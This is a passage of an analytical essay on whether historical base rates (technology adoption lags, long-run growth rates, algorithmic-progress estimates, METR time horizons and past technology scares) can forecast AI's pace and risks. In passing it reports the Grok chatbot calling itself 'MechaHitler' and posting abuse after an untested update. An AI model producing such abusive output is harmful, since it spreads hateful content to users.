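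Survivorship bias affects the country data directly, because Fink and colleagues, following earlier work, chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Their data therefore show how long successful technologies took to spread, but not how often technologies succeed.

Suppose 20 inventions attract the same excitement. Five of them reach half of all households, after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, and the other 15 never do. A historian who studies the five successes will say that such inventions take 20 years on average. But the next such invention has a three in 20, or 15%, chance of reaching half of all households within 20 years.

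David's history of computing describes machines built only for word processing, which made up one of the largest markets for specialised computers in the 1970s and were displaced by personal computers in the mid-1980s. A forecaster who had fitted an S-curve to the early sales of these word processors would have predicted a long future for them.

Generative AI has avoided the most common kind of failure, since more than half of American adults use it. But particular applications could still disappear, as the word-processing machine did. Selection also affects the argument for slow change, because its examples, electricity and the computer, are among the most important technologies in history. Anyone who uses them to predict how slowly AI will change the economy is assuming that its eventual effects will be enormous.

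### How many people use AI, and how much

Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the most detailed survey of generative AI use in the United States, found in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that 54.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 used it, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts use at about 53% within three years of the first mass-market product, and concludes that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, use had reached 62% by May 2026.

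Adoption curves differ greatly between populations. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that the share of students at one US college who used generative AI for their studies rose from 9.4% before spring 2023 to 82.7% in autumn 2024. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 63.5% of Korean workers had ever used generative AI and 51.8% had used it for work.

Business surveys produce much lower numbers than worker surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers told Bick and colleagues in November that they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right. If 10 out of 100 firms use AI and together employ 60% of all workers, the adoption rate is 10% for firms and 60% for workers. Employees can also use a chatbot at work without their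 firm having adopted AI.

The trend in the business figures is harder to trust because the US Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. According to the Federal Reserve (2026) version of Allen's note, the Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and now asks about use in any business function. A firm that used AI only in its accounts department could therefore have changed its answer from no to yes without changing how it used AI. Allen reports growth of 68% over the year to September 2025, before the question changed, and this is a better guide to the trend than any comparison between answers to the old and new questions.

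The table shows how far the answer depends on the measure. (The daily figure is a calculation from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's finding that a quarter of users use these tools every day. Narayanan presented the figure for working hours in slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*.)

| Measure of AI use | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at work or at home | 62% | May 2026 |
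| People who use it every day | about 16% | May 2026 |
| US workers who use it for work | about 41% | November 2025 |
| US firms that have adopted AI | about 18% | end of 2025 |
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | about 2024 |

Much of the argument about speed depends on which adoption figures people quote. In a passage that the blogger oliviahelens reproduces in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that 40% of American adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% had adopted personal computers after three years. They object that this comparison leaves out how many hours people spend using each and how much a computer cost.

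The newest data on intensity come from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which of those they used generative AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used generative AI in four in five occupations, but more than 70% did in one in six. The share of workers using it for a particular task passed 20% for two in five tasks and never passed 70%. People who did nearly the same work often differed in whether they used it.

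These figures don't show where use will level off. Workers who had used generative AI for longer used it for more of their tasks, and those whose jobs included one task well suited to it were more likely to use it for the others too. Bick and colleagues think people may have to learn how to use it only once, after which further uses take little effort. If so, shallow use is partly an early stage on the curve. But they also found low use in clerical work, which earlier studies had rated as highly exposed to AI. They suggest that rules on compliance and data privacy may be holding it back, and more experience with chatbots wouldn't remove those rules.

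### From use to output and wages

The share of working hours in which people use AI limits how much it can have raised output so far. Suppose people work twice as fast whenever they use generative AI. If they use it for 3.5% of their hours and spend the time they save on equally useful work, output rises by 3.5%. If they use it for 0.5% of their hours, the bottom of Narayanan's range, output rises by 0.5%. These estimates are out of date, and the share of hours has probably grown. The calculation also ignores anything that AI does without a worker present. Still, in an economy where 62% of people use AI, it could easily have raised output by only a few percent.

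Effects this small are hard to find in national statistics, where many other things change at the same time. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas keeps a running review of the evidence. He first wrote that the gains found in studies of individual workers weren't yet visible in national figures. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, which he thinks shows signs of gains from AI. If he is right, these signs appeared little more than three years after ChatGPT's release, much sooner than the histories of electricity and the computer would suggest. But they fall far short of the surge of the 1920s, and a later revision could erase them.

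Some of the benefits of AI don't count as output. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. That equals about half a percent of US output. Like David's telephone bookings, most of this value is missing from the productivity figures, because people get generative AI cheaply or free.

Effects on wages depend on which tasks AI takes over. Bick and colleagues cite earlier research showing that tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while tasks that complement it gain value. Average pay could therefore stay the same while some people lose and others gain. Many studies of jobs use logs of chatbot conversations to identify the affected workers, a method that Bick and colleagues argue is likely to be inaccurate. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were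 classed as "edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. Most people who edit do so as part of other work, such as writing a legal brief. A study that counts them all as editors can miss an effect on lawyers or attribute it to the wrong occupation.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only go so fast. Companies can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, which they think has made adoption slightly faster. They say it feels much faster because people have to decide immediately whether to use each new feature. With the internet, people had years to get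 used to it while prices fell.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. US air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Their newsletter also examines what headline adoption figures count. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that figure included those using software to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

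One of their examples supports their argument less than they suggest. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. If the main obstacle was having to choose the model from a menu, the low figure reflected poor design rather than habits that take decades to change. A software update won't remove other obstacles, such as medical liability.

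### Fast adopters and AI that does the adopting

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update. The company briefly withdrew Grok and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

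The argument is strongest where firms compete freely. Suppose firms that rely heavily on AI start with 10% of an industry's output, and their output grows 30% faster each year than that of their rivals. They will produce half of the industry's output after a little over eight years, even if no cautious firm changes its methods. In a hospital system or air traffic control, newcomers can't take over the market in this way, and cautious organisations determine how fast AI spreads. Grok is also a weak example for the economy as a whole, since carelessness harms a social network less than it harms a hospital.

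AI might also speed up its own adoption by doing the work involved. Earlier technologies couldn't install themselves, retrain staff or rewrite a company's procedures. AI can already help with the software and the training, though people still do much of this work. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its systems to their needs.

The size of this effect depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a hospital needs five years to install a system that reads scans and train its staff, and regulators and insurers then need another five to change their rules. If AI does the hospital's part in six months, the total falls from ten years to five and a half. Making the AI even faster can save at most another six months. Getting below five years would require regulators and insurers to move faster too, and they may have good reasons not to.

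The historical average adoption lag combines delays from learning and reorganisation with delays from permission, physical construction and the need for many parties to agree. It probably overstates the lag for AI where the delay comes mainly from learning and reorganisation, and is a better guide where the other causes matter more. No past technology did its own installation, so there is no base rate for technologies that do.

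AI research is the most important special case. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years, long before most of the economy has adapted. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the dispute to this point. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superhuman AI largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated exchanges between research and practical use, which would tie it to the slower pace at which customers adopt AI. A laboratory that uses AI for its own research only has to persuade its own staff to adopt it, so lags measured across countries or industries don't apply to that step. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement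 happens.

### Adoption and the arrival of new abilities

Comin and Hobijn measure adoption lags from the date a technology is invented, so we can't use them to predict when an invention will happen. Someone could accept all their data, expect human-level AI in 2028, and still think that most of the world's firms will be adapting to it in the 2050s. Sceptics who cite the slow spread of electricity against short AI timelines are therefore using evidence about adoption to answer a question about invention.

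Past adoption curves are most useful for forecasting effects that require many organisations to change, such as a large rise in national output or the loss of most office jobs. They are a good reason to add years to any forecast of these effects that is based only on how AI performs in tests. They offer much less reassurance about harms that a few people could cause with a single system. For example, a criminal group could use AI to break into banks without the banks first changing how they work.

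Rapid adoption is also weak evidence that human-level AI is near, because a free chatbot that writes essays and answers questions would have attracted a huge number of users whether human-level AI was five years away or fifty. Adoption matters more as a source of money, since paying customers help AI companies buy computing power and hire researchers, which can lead to new abilities sooner.

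## Averages of past economic growth and technical progress

Even if firms adopt AI quickly, it will have to break a steady historical trend to transform economic growth. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016), by the economist Charles Jones, shows that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without changing the rate for long. Forecasts of "explosive growth", usually defined as output growth of 30% a year or more, look implausible next to this record.

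Over the past ten thousand years, however, economic growth has sped up enormously. World output took many centuries to double in ancient times and now takes little more than twenty years. Given that longer record, a forecast of constant growth looks unusual, and people who expect AI to bring upheaval cite the acceleration as a precedent. They disagree with people who forecast constant growth largely because the two groups start the record at different dates.

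### One series, four forecasts

Suppose an economy's output is 1 in year 0 and doubles by 800, again by 1200, again by 1400 and again by 1500, when it reaches 16. An economist in 1500 wants to forecast output in 1600.

| Record used | Doubling time | Forecast for 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,500 years | 375 years on average | 19 |
| The last 300 years | 150 years on average | 25 |
| The last 100 years | 100 years | 32 |
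| The pattern of doublings | 50 years, then 25, then 12.5 and so on | infinite |

The arithmetic is right in every row. An economist whose records begin in 1400 can't see that growth has sped up. The pattern in the last row must eventually break, because no economy can produce an infinite amount, but that doesn't mean it will break in 1500. To choose between the rows, the economist has to know why growth sped up and whether the cause is still present.

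The real 2% average is also subject to a selection effect. The United States is an obvious choice of "leading economy" partly because it kept growing for 150 years. A forecaster in 1900 could just as well have picked Argentina, then one of the richest countries, and its growth would have fallen far short of the forecast.

### Growth modes and accelerating curves

The economist Robin Hanson divided economic history into periods of steady growth in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In the rounded figures he used later, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. If a third speedup of similar size came next, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

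Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. He had two changes of mode to count, one more than four times as large as the other. Two cases can show that such changes are possible, but they are a very poor guide to whether or when another will come.

David Roodman fitted one continuously accelerating curve instead, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy. In its simplest form his model is

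growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is above zero, a richer world grows faster, and output becomes infinite on a particular date. Roodman's data, which run from 10,000 BC to 2019, gave a B of about 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. He took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limited natural resources.

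The curve also fits recent growth badly. According to the equation, infinite output is 1/(B × current growth rate) years away. World output was growing by about 3% a year in 2019, which gives 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, and so a date of about 2080. To reach infinity by 2047, output would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019.

A common explanation for both the acceleration and the later slowdown is a loop between people and ideas. Better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas improved farming again. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. If this is right, Roodman's curve extends a process that has largely stopped, and the 2% average comes from the period since the process began to weaken.

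In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that the data show a long acceleration in growth. He argues that the figures for ancient populations are little better than guesses, and that only the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution has strong evidence. Errors in ancient figures can greatly change the estimated growth rates. Suppose a region's population is estimated to have grown from 100 million to 200 million over a millennium, or 0.07% a year. If the starting figure could be anything from 50 to 150 million, the growth rate could be anything from 0.14% to 0.03%. A curve through several such points may show acceleration, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on which guesses are wrong.

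In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could raise economic growth about tenfold. Their main argument that it could is that AI might restore the loop in which more output leads to more workers, since firms can turn extra output into chips, and so into AI workers, much faster than families can raise children. They weighed nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks in production and slow automation, and judged that most were probably not decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

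The 2% average growth rate is a sensible default for a world in which AI helps people work, but it comes entirely from a period in which no machine could replace them. The long acceleration in growth also can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because forecasts of explosive growth assume that such AI already exists.

### Bio Anchors and the rate of algorithmic progress

AI forecasters have also relied on past rates. In her 2020 Bio Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation training human-level AI would take and when a developer could afford it. She based her estimates of the computation required on biology. One started from the computing power of the human brain, and another from all the computation done by animal brains over evolution, about 10^45 operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23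 operations.

To estimate when companies could train human-level AI, Cotra projected how much they would spend on computation, how fast it would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The product of these three trends is the growth of "effective computation". Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

A 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, examines why that date now looks about twenty years too late, using John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient, a tripling.

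Her forecast of annual growth was therefore too low by a factor of three. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3, and everything else, such as longer training runs, accounts for 1.3. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the 3.6-fold a year she forecast and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 model halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system nobody has built. Astral Codex Ten blames the choice of task, because researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on an old image test, while the hardest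 tasks still left plenty of room for improvement.

Later work gives a range of rates. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data of different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The table converts these results to yearly gains, assuming that Patel and Han's two factors multiply.

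| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 forecast | Human-level AI | 1.3-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Epoch AI's data, used by Crox | Leading models | 3.0-fold |

Cotra's figure lies outside Ho and colleagues' interval, but the figure from her main source lies inside it. Her adjustment made a low estimate worse, and omitting it would have closed roughly a third of the gap, measured in ratios. Still, algorithmic progress has no single past rate to look up, and even the better estimates differ enough to move a forecast by years.

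The verdict that Bio Anchors was twenty years out also calls for some caution. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so the retrospective compares an old forecast with newer ones. Its corrected date of 2030 also comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. That version had already moved the date from 2053 to 2043, so the corrected rates account for only 13 years of the 23-year shift.

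A wider range of inputs would have improved Cotra's estimate. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she had used single values for important rates, which made the result look more certain than it was.

### A sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss curve

Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and their "loss" measures how badly they predict. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In November 2026, Cotra, now at METR, and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about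 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

On those lines, loss fell by about 0.07 in the first three years or so and by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break. The average over the whole period is about 0.05 a year, which doesn't match the rate in either part. Anyone using the 2022 to 2025 average to forecast 2026 would have predicted far too small a drop.

It would be just as hasty to assume that AI now improves seven times as fast as before. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the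 stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The slow early rate of improvement in loss therefore did not measure AI progress as a whole.

OpenAI may also have been catching up. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the rate should fall again once the backlog is gone. The measurement is also in doubt, since the sample of code was small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact.

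Broader measures haven't shown a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. If so, two capability indexes might miss an improvement that shows up in the loss. The explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis. The sevenfold figure is better evidence of a real change at OpenAI than of how fast AI will improve next year.

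### Curves fitted to a few points

People who extrapolate a trend most often use METR's "time horizon", a measure of task length. *METR Time Horizons* describes how its growth rate depends on the period chosen. Horizons doubled every seven months over the longer record (3.3-fold a year), but about every three and a half months among models from 2024 and 2025 (about tenfold a year). A five-hour horizon would grow in a year to 16 hours at the slower rate and 54 hours at the faster one.

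In January 2026, Cotra had to choose between a long-run trend and a recent speed-up when forecasting AI time horizons. The best measured horizon at 50% success was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her forecast to 24 in case the speed-up was real. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model. But the test had few tasks that long, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that includes both almost no improvement and a thirteenfold one.

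*AI 2027* gave a recent speed-up much more weight. One of its models, from April 2025, extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success to forecast when AI would outdo the best human programmers. The length started at 15 minutes, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. In the version given 45% of the weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on), so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

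The critic titotal objected that this curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the AI's starting horizon. Even an AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite one in 45 months. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. There are too few points to tell which curve is right, so the forecast depends on which one is chosen.

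*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agrees that many curves fit the data. Correcting errors that titotal and another critic had found, and making a few other improvements, moved one author's median arrival date for such a system from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of its arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The response still defends the accelerating curve and would now give it a probability of more than 45%. It argues that an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, which steady doublings never reach. It also argues that very long tasks depend on the same planning skills, so an AI that learns to manage a one-year project has learned most of what it needs for a two-year one.

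This is a reasonable argument that doublings will eventually get faster, but it doesn't show that they had begun to do so by 2025, or that each would take 10% less time than the last. Part of the speed-up may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The model starts at 15 minutes, in the middle of the easier range.

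Other checks support the trend in time horizons more strongly than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long tasks take people and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its internal work.

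The team behind the scenario has since changed its forecasts again. Progress had been slower than the scenario predicted, but in November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers, a harder milestone than programming, would probably arrive in 2027. The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI.

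That estimate also depends on how one reads a short record. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have gained later from the same large-scale training of reasoning models, in which case there is no reason to expect another doubling. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that two straight lines, with a break around the arrival of reasoning models, fit three of its four measures best, while the fourth showed no acceleration.

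### How rare sudden jumps are

People who expect gradual change often argue that sudden jumps in technology are rare. The best data come from AI Impacts, whose *Discontinuous progress investigation* sought a baseline for AI that later evidence could adjust. The project measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, across 37 technological trends, ten events each clearly brought more than a century's progress at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years' worth.

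The 37 trends weren't a random sample. Grace mentions in a footnote that AI Impacts offered bounties for examples of jumps. Trends with a famous jump were therefore more likely to enter the study. Grace calculated that 32% of the trends had at least one large, well-supported jump, and warned that this could at best be an upper limit for technology in general. The trends also overlap. The study treats passenger speed and military payload speed across the Atlantic as separate trends, although one new kind of aircraft can set records in both.

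When a jump is measured in years of earlier progress, its size depends on the period used to calculate the earlier rate. Suppose a record rises from 100 to 200 over a century, with half of the gain in the last ten years, and then jumps to 350. The jump equals 150 years of progress at the century's average rate of 1 a year, but only 30 years at the last decade's rate of 5 a year, in which case it no longer counts as large.

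When a jump is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, it can be enormous simply because earlier progress was slow. In AI Impacts' (2015) list of the fastest ways to carry a military payload across the Atlantic, Columbus's second voyage, at 5.8 knots, counts as a jump of 1,465 years, while the first intercontinental missile, at about 10,000 knots, counts as roughly 500. AI Impacts also found that penicillin, a famous breakthrough, caused no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis.

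How rare large jumps are depends on how many trends and years are counted. Grace put the average at about 0.001 large jumps per trend per year, which gives any one trend about a 1% chance in a decade. Someone who follows 100 unrelated trends should expect about one large jump in that decade. AI researchers follow a great many measures, so a jump in one of them would be surprising only if that measure had been chosen in advance.

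Even if there were no jumps, change could still be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that the history of world output can count as continuous, because it follows a single curve, or as discontinuous, because the Industrial Revolution was so sudden on a scale of millennia. OpenAI's loss curve also shows fast change without a large jump, but over months. In the nine months after the break in the curve, loss fell by as much as it would have in about five years at the earlier rate, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold even if we count all nine months as a single step.

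## The argument from past scares about technology

Records of growth and technical progress can show how fast the world has changed, but not how dangerous the next change will be. People who think the danger from AI is exaggerated usually cite past scares about technology instead. They say that people have feared almost every important new technology, that most of the predicted disasters didn't happen, and that the ones predicted for AI probably won't either.

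Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. In a 2023 public debate, he added that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers couldn't breathe on a train at 50 km/h. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts how a man named de Strata begged the Doge of Venice to act against printing because cheap copies of Ovid were teaching young girls to sin.

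The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same argument in *Why AI will save the world* (2023). He wrote that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and he cited the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper warnings that LeCun also uses. He conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear.

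In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more serious case, because his examples are predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. After the First World War, politicians and writers expected new weapons to do it. After the Second World War, people feared nuclear explosions, then worldwide fallout, then a "nuclear winter" caused by smoke blocking the sun. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that resources would run out and pollution would poison the world. Fears about global warming came next, followed by fears about AI.

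Landau-Taylor finds a common pattern. Thinkers show that something could end civilisation if taken to an extreme. Some of them then describe it happening within a decade or two, popularisers drop the caveats, and after 20 or 30 years most people lose interest. He thinks the error usually lies in the leap from "possible" to "soon". He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, agrees that technology has become more destructive since 1918, and does not conclude that AI is safe.

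### How people compile lists of scares

LeCun's examples are all things that people still use. This is survivorship bias, because technologies that prove too dangerous tend to disappear. Nobody now crosses the Atlantic in a hydrogen airship or drinks radioactive water for high blood pressure, so these rarely come to mind when people list past scares about technology.

Some lists include only false alarms by design, so readers can't use them to estimate how often scares are unfounded. One example is *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, published by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, includes only hazards that someone had warned about and nobody had acted to prevent. The false-alarm rate is 100% in the first list and zero in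 the second because of how the compilers chose their cases.

Lists of scares also leave out dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. In *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996), the sociologist Allan Mazur recalls several others from his childhood. Shoe shops let customers look at their toes through an X-ray machine, and in 1944 doctors shrank his infected tonsils with X-rays, a treatment later found to cause thyroid cancer. Between 1917 and 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium and shaped their brushes with their tongues, and eighteen of them had died by 1931.

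The blogger Scott Alexander argues that the coffee example by itself shows only that a fear can be groundless, which everybody already knew. It might be meant to remind people of many similar cases. Those would support the argument from past scares only if groundless fears were more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this.

A single false alarm could be weak evidence about how many past scares were false, depending on how the speaker found it. Suppose there are 100 old scares on record. A scare picked at random is 1.8 times as likely to be a false alarm if 90 of them were false as if 50 were. But someone who looks for a false alarm will find one in either case, so their example is not evidence about the proportion.

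### The missing counts

To find out how well warnings predict serious harm, we would need to sort technologies by whether people warned of it and whether it occurred. The table does this for 1,000 imaginary technologies.

| | Serious harm | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People warned of it | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Nobody warned of it | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The argument from past scares is right that four out of five warnings here are false alarms. But the technologies that people warned about have a 20% chance of causing serious harm, compared with 5% for all technologies, and are six times as likely to be harmful as those that drew no warning. To show that warnings are worthless, a sceptic would need to compare the rate of harm among technologies that drew warnings (the top row) with the rate among those that didn't (the bottom row).

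The Pessimists Archive takes its examples from the 80 technologies that were feared but harmless, and *Late lessons* from the 20 that were feared and harmful. X-rays for tonsils belong with the 30 that were harmful but not feared, at least when doctors adopted them. Hardly anyone collects cases like the 870 that were neither feared nor harmful, because there is no story in them. We therefore have plenty of historical anecdotes for the table but no reliable totals.

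Warnings that people act on make the sorting harder still, because a warning that leads people to prevent the harm looks like a false alarm to anyone who checks only whether the harm occurred. Programmers spent more than a decade correcting the two-digit dates that threatened to disrupt computers on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, and many people decided that the problem had never been real. Landau-Taylor lists pollution among the failed prophecies, but he also explains that most rich countries required cleaner industry in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

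### Three attempts at a count

A few researchers have gone through past warnings systematically, mostly warnings about health and the environment. Their results differ enormously.

Kesten Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong looked for past alarms that resembled the alarm over global warming. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011), an unpublished paper, reports that they gathered 71 suggestions from the literature and from experts, kept 26, and judged that none of the 26 forecasts had been accurate.

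The statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two cases he knew about in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). Green and Armstrong had given the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, a score of −1, meaning that the effect was the opposite of the one predicted, as if radon prevented cancer. As far as Gelman knew, radon caused several thousand cancers a year in the United States. He agreed that fears about power lines and cancer had been groundless, but he thought the right score was 0. He also objected to comparing dangers of limited size with one that might have no clear limit. The same objection applies to comparing AI with coffee.

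Mazur made a more careful count in a book reviewed by J. W. Anderson in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He used evidence from later decades to judge the warnings in 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, all from a list that another researcher had published in 1977. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. The cases included asbestos, thalidomide, the sweetener cyclamate and the flavouring MSG, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* Mazur didn't choose the cases to prove a point, but they had all become public controversies, so warnings that experts quickly dismissed or quietly acted on are probably missing. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true share of valid warnings could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

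In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that sceptics had described as needless regulation and checked each against the scientific literature. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a false alarm.

| Count | Where the cases came from | Result |
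|---|---|---|
| Green | 26 alarms thought to resemble global warming | none accurate |
| Mazur | 31 public controversies over health risks | 18 valid, 13 not |
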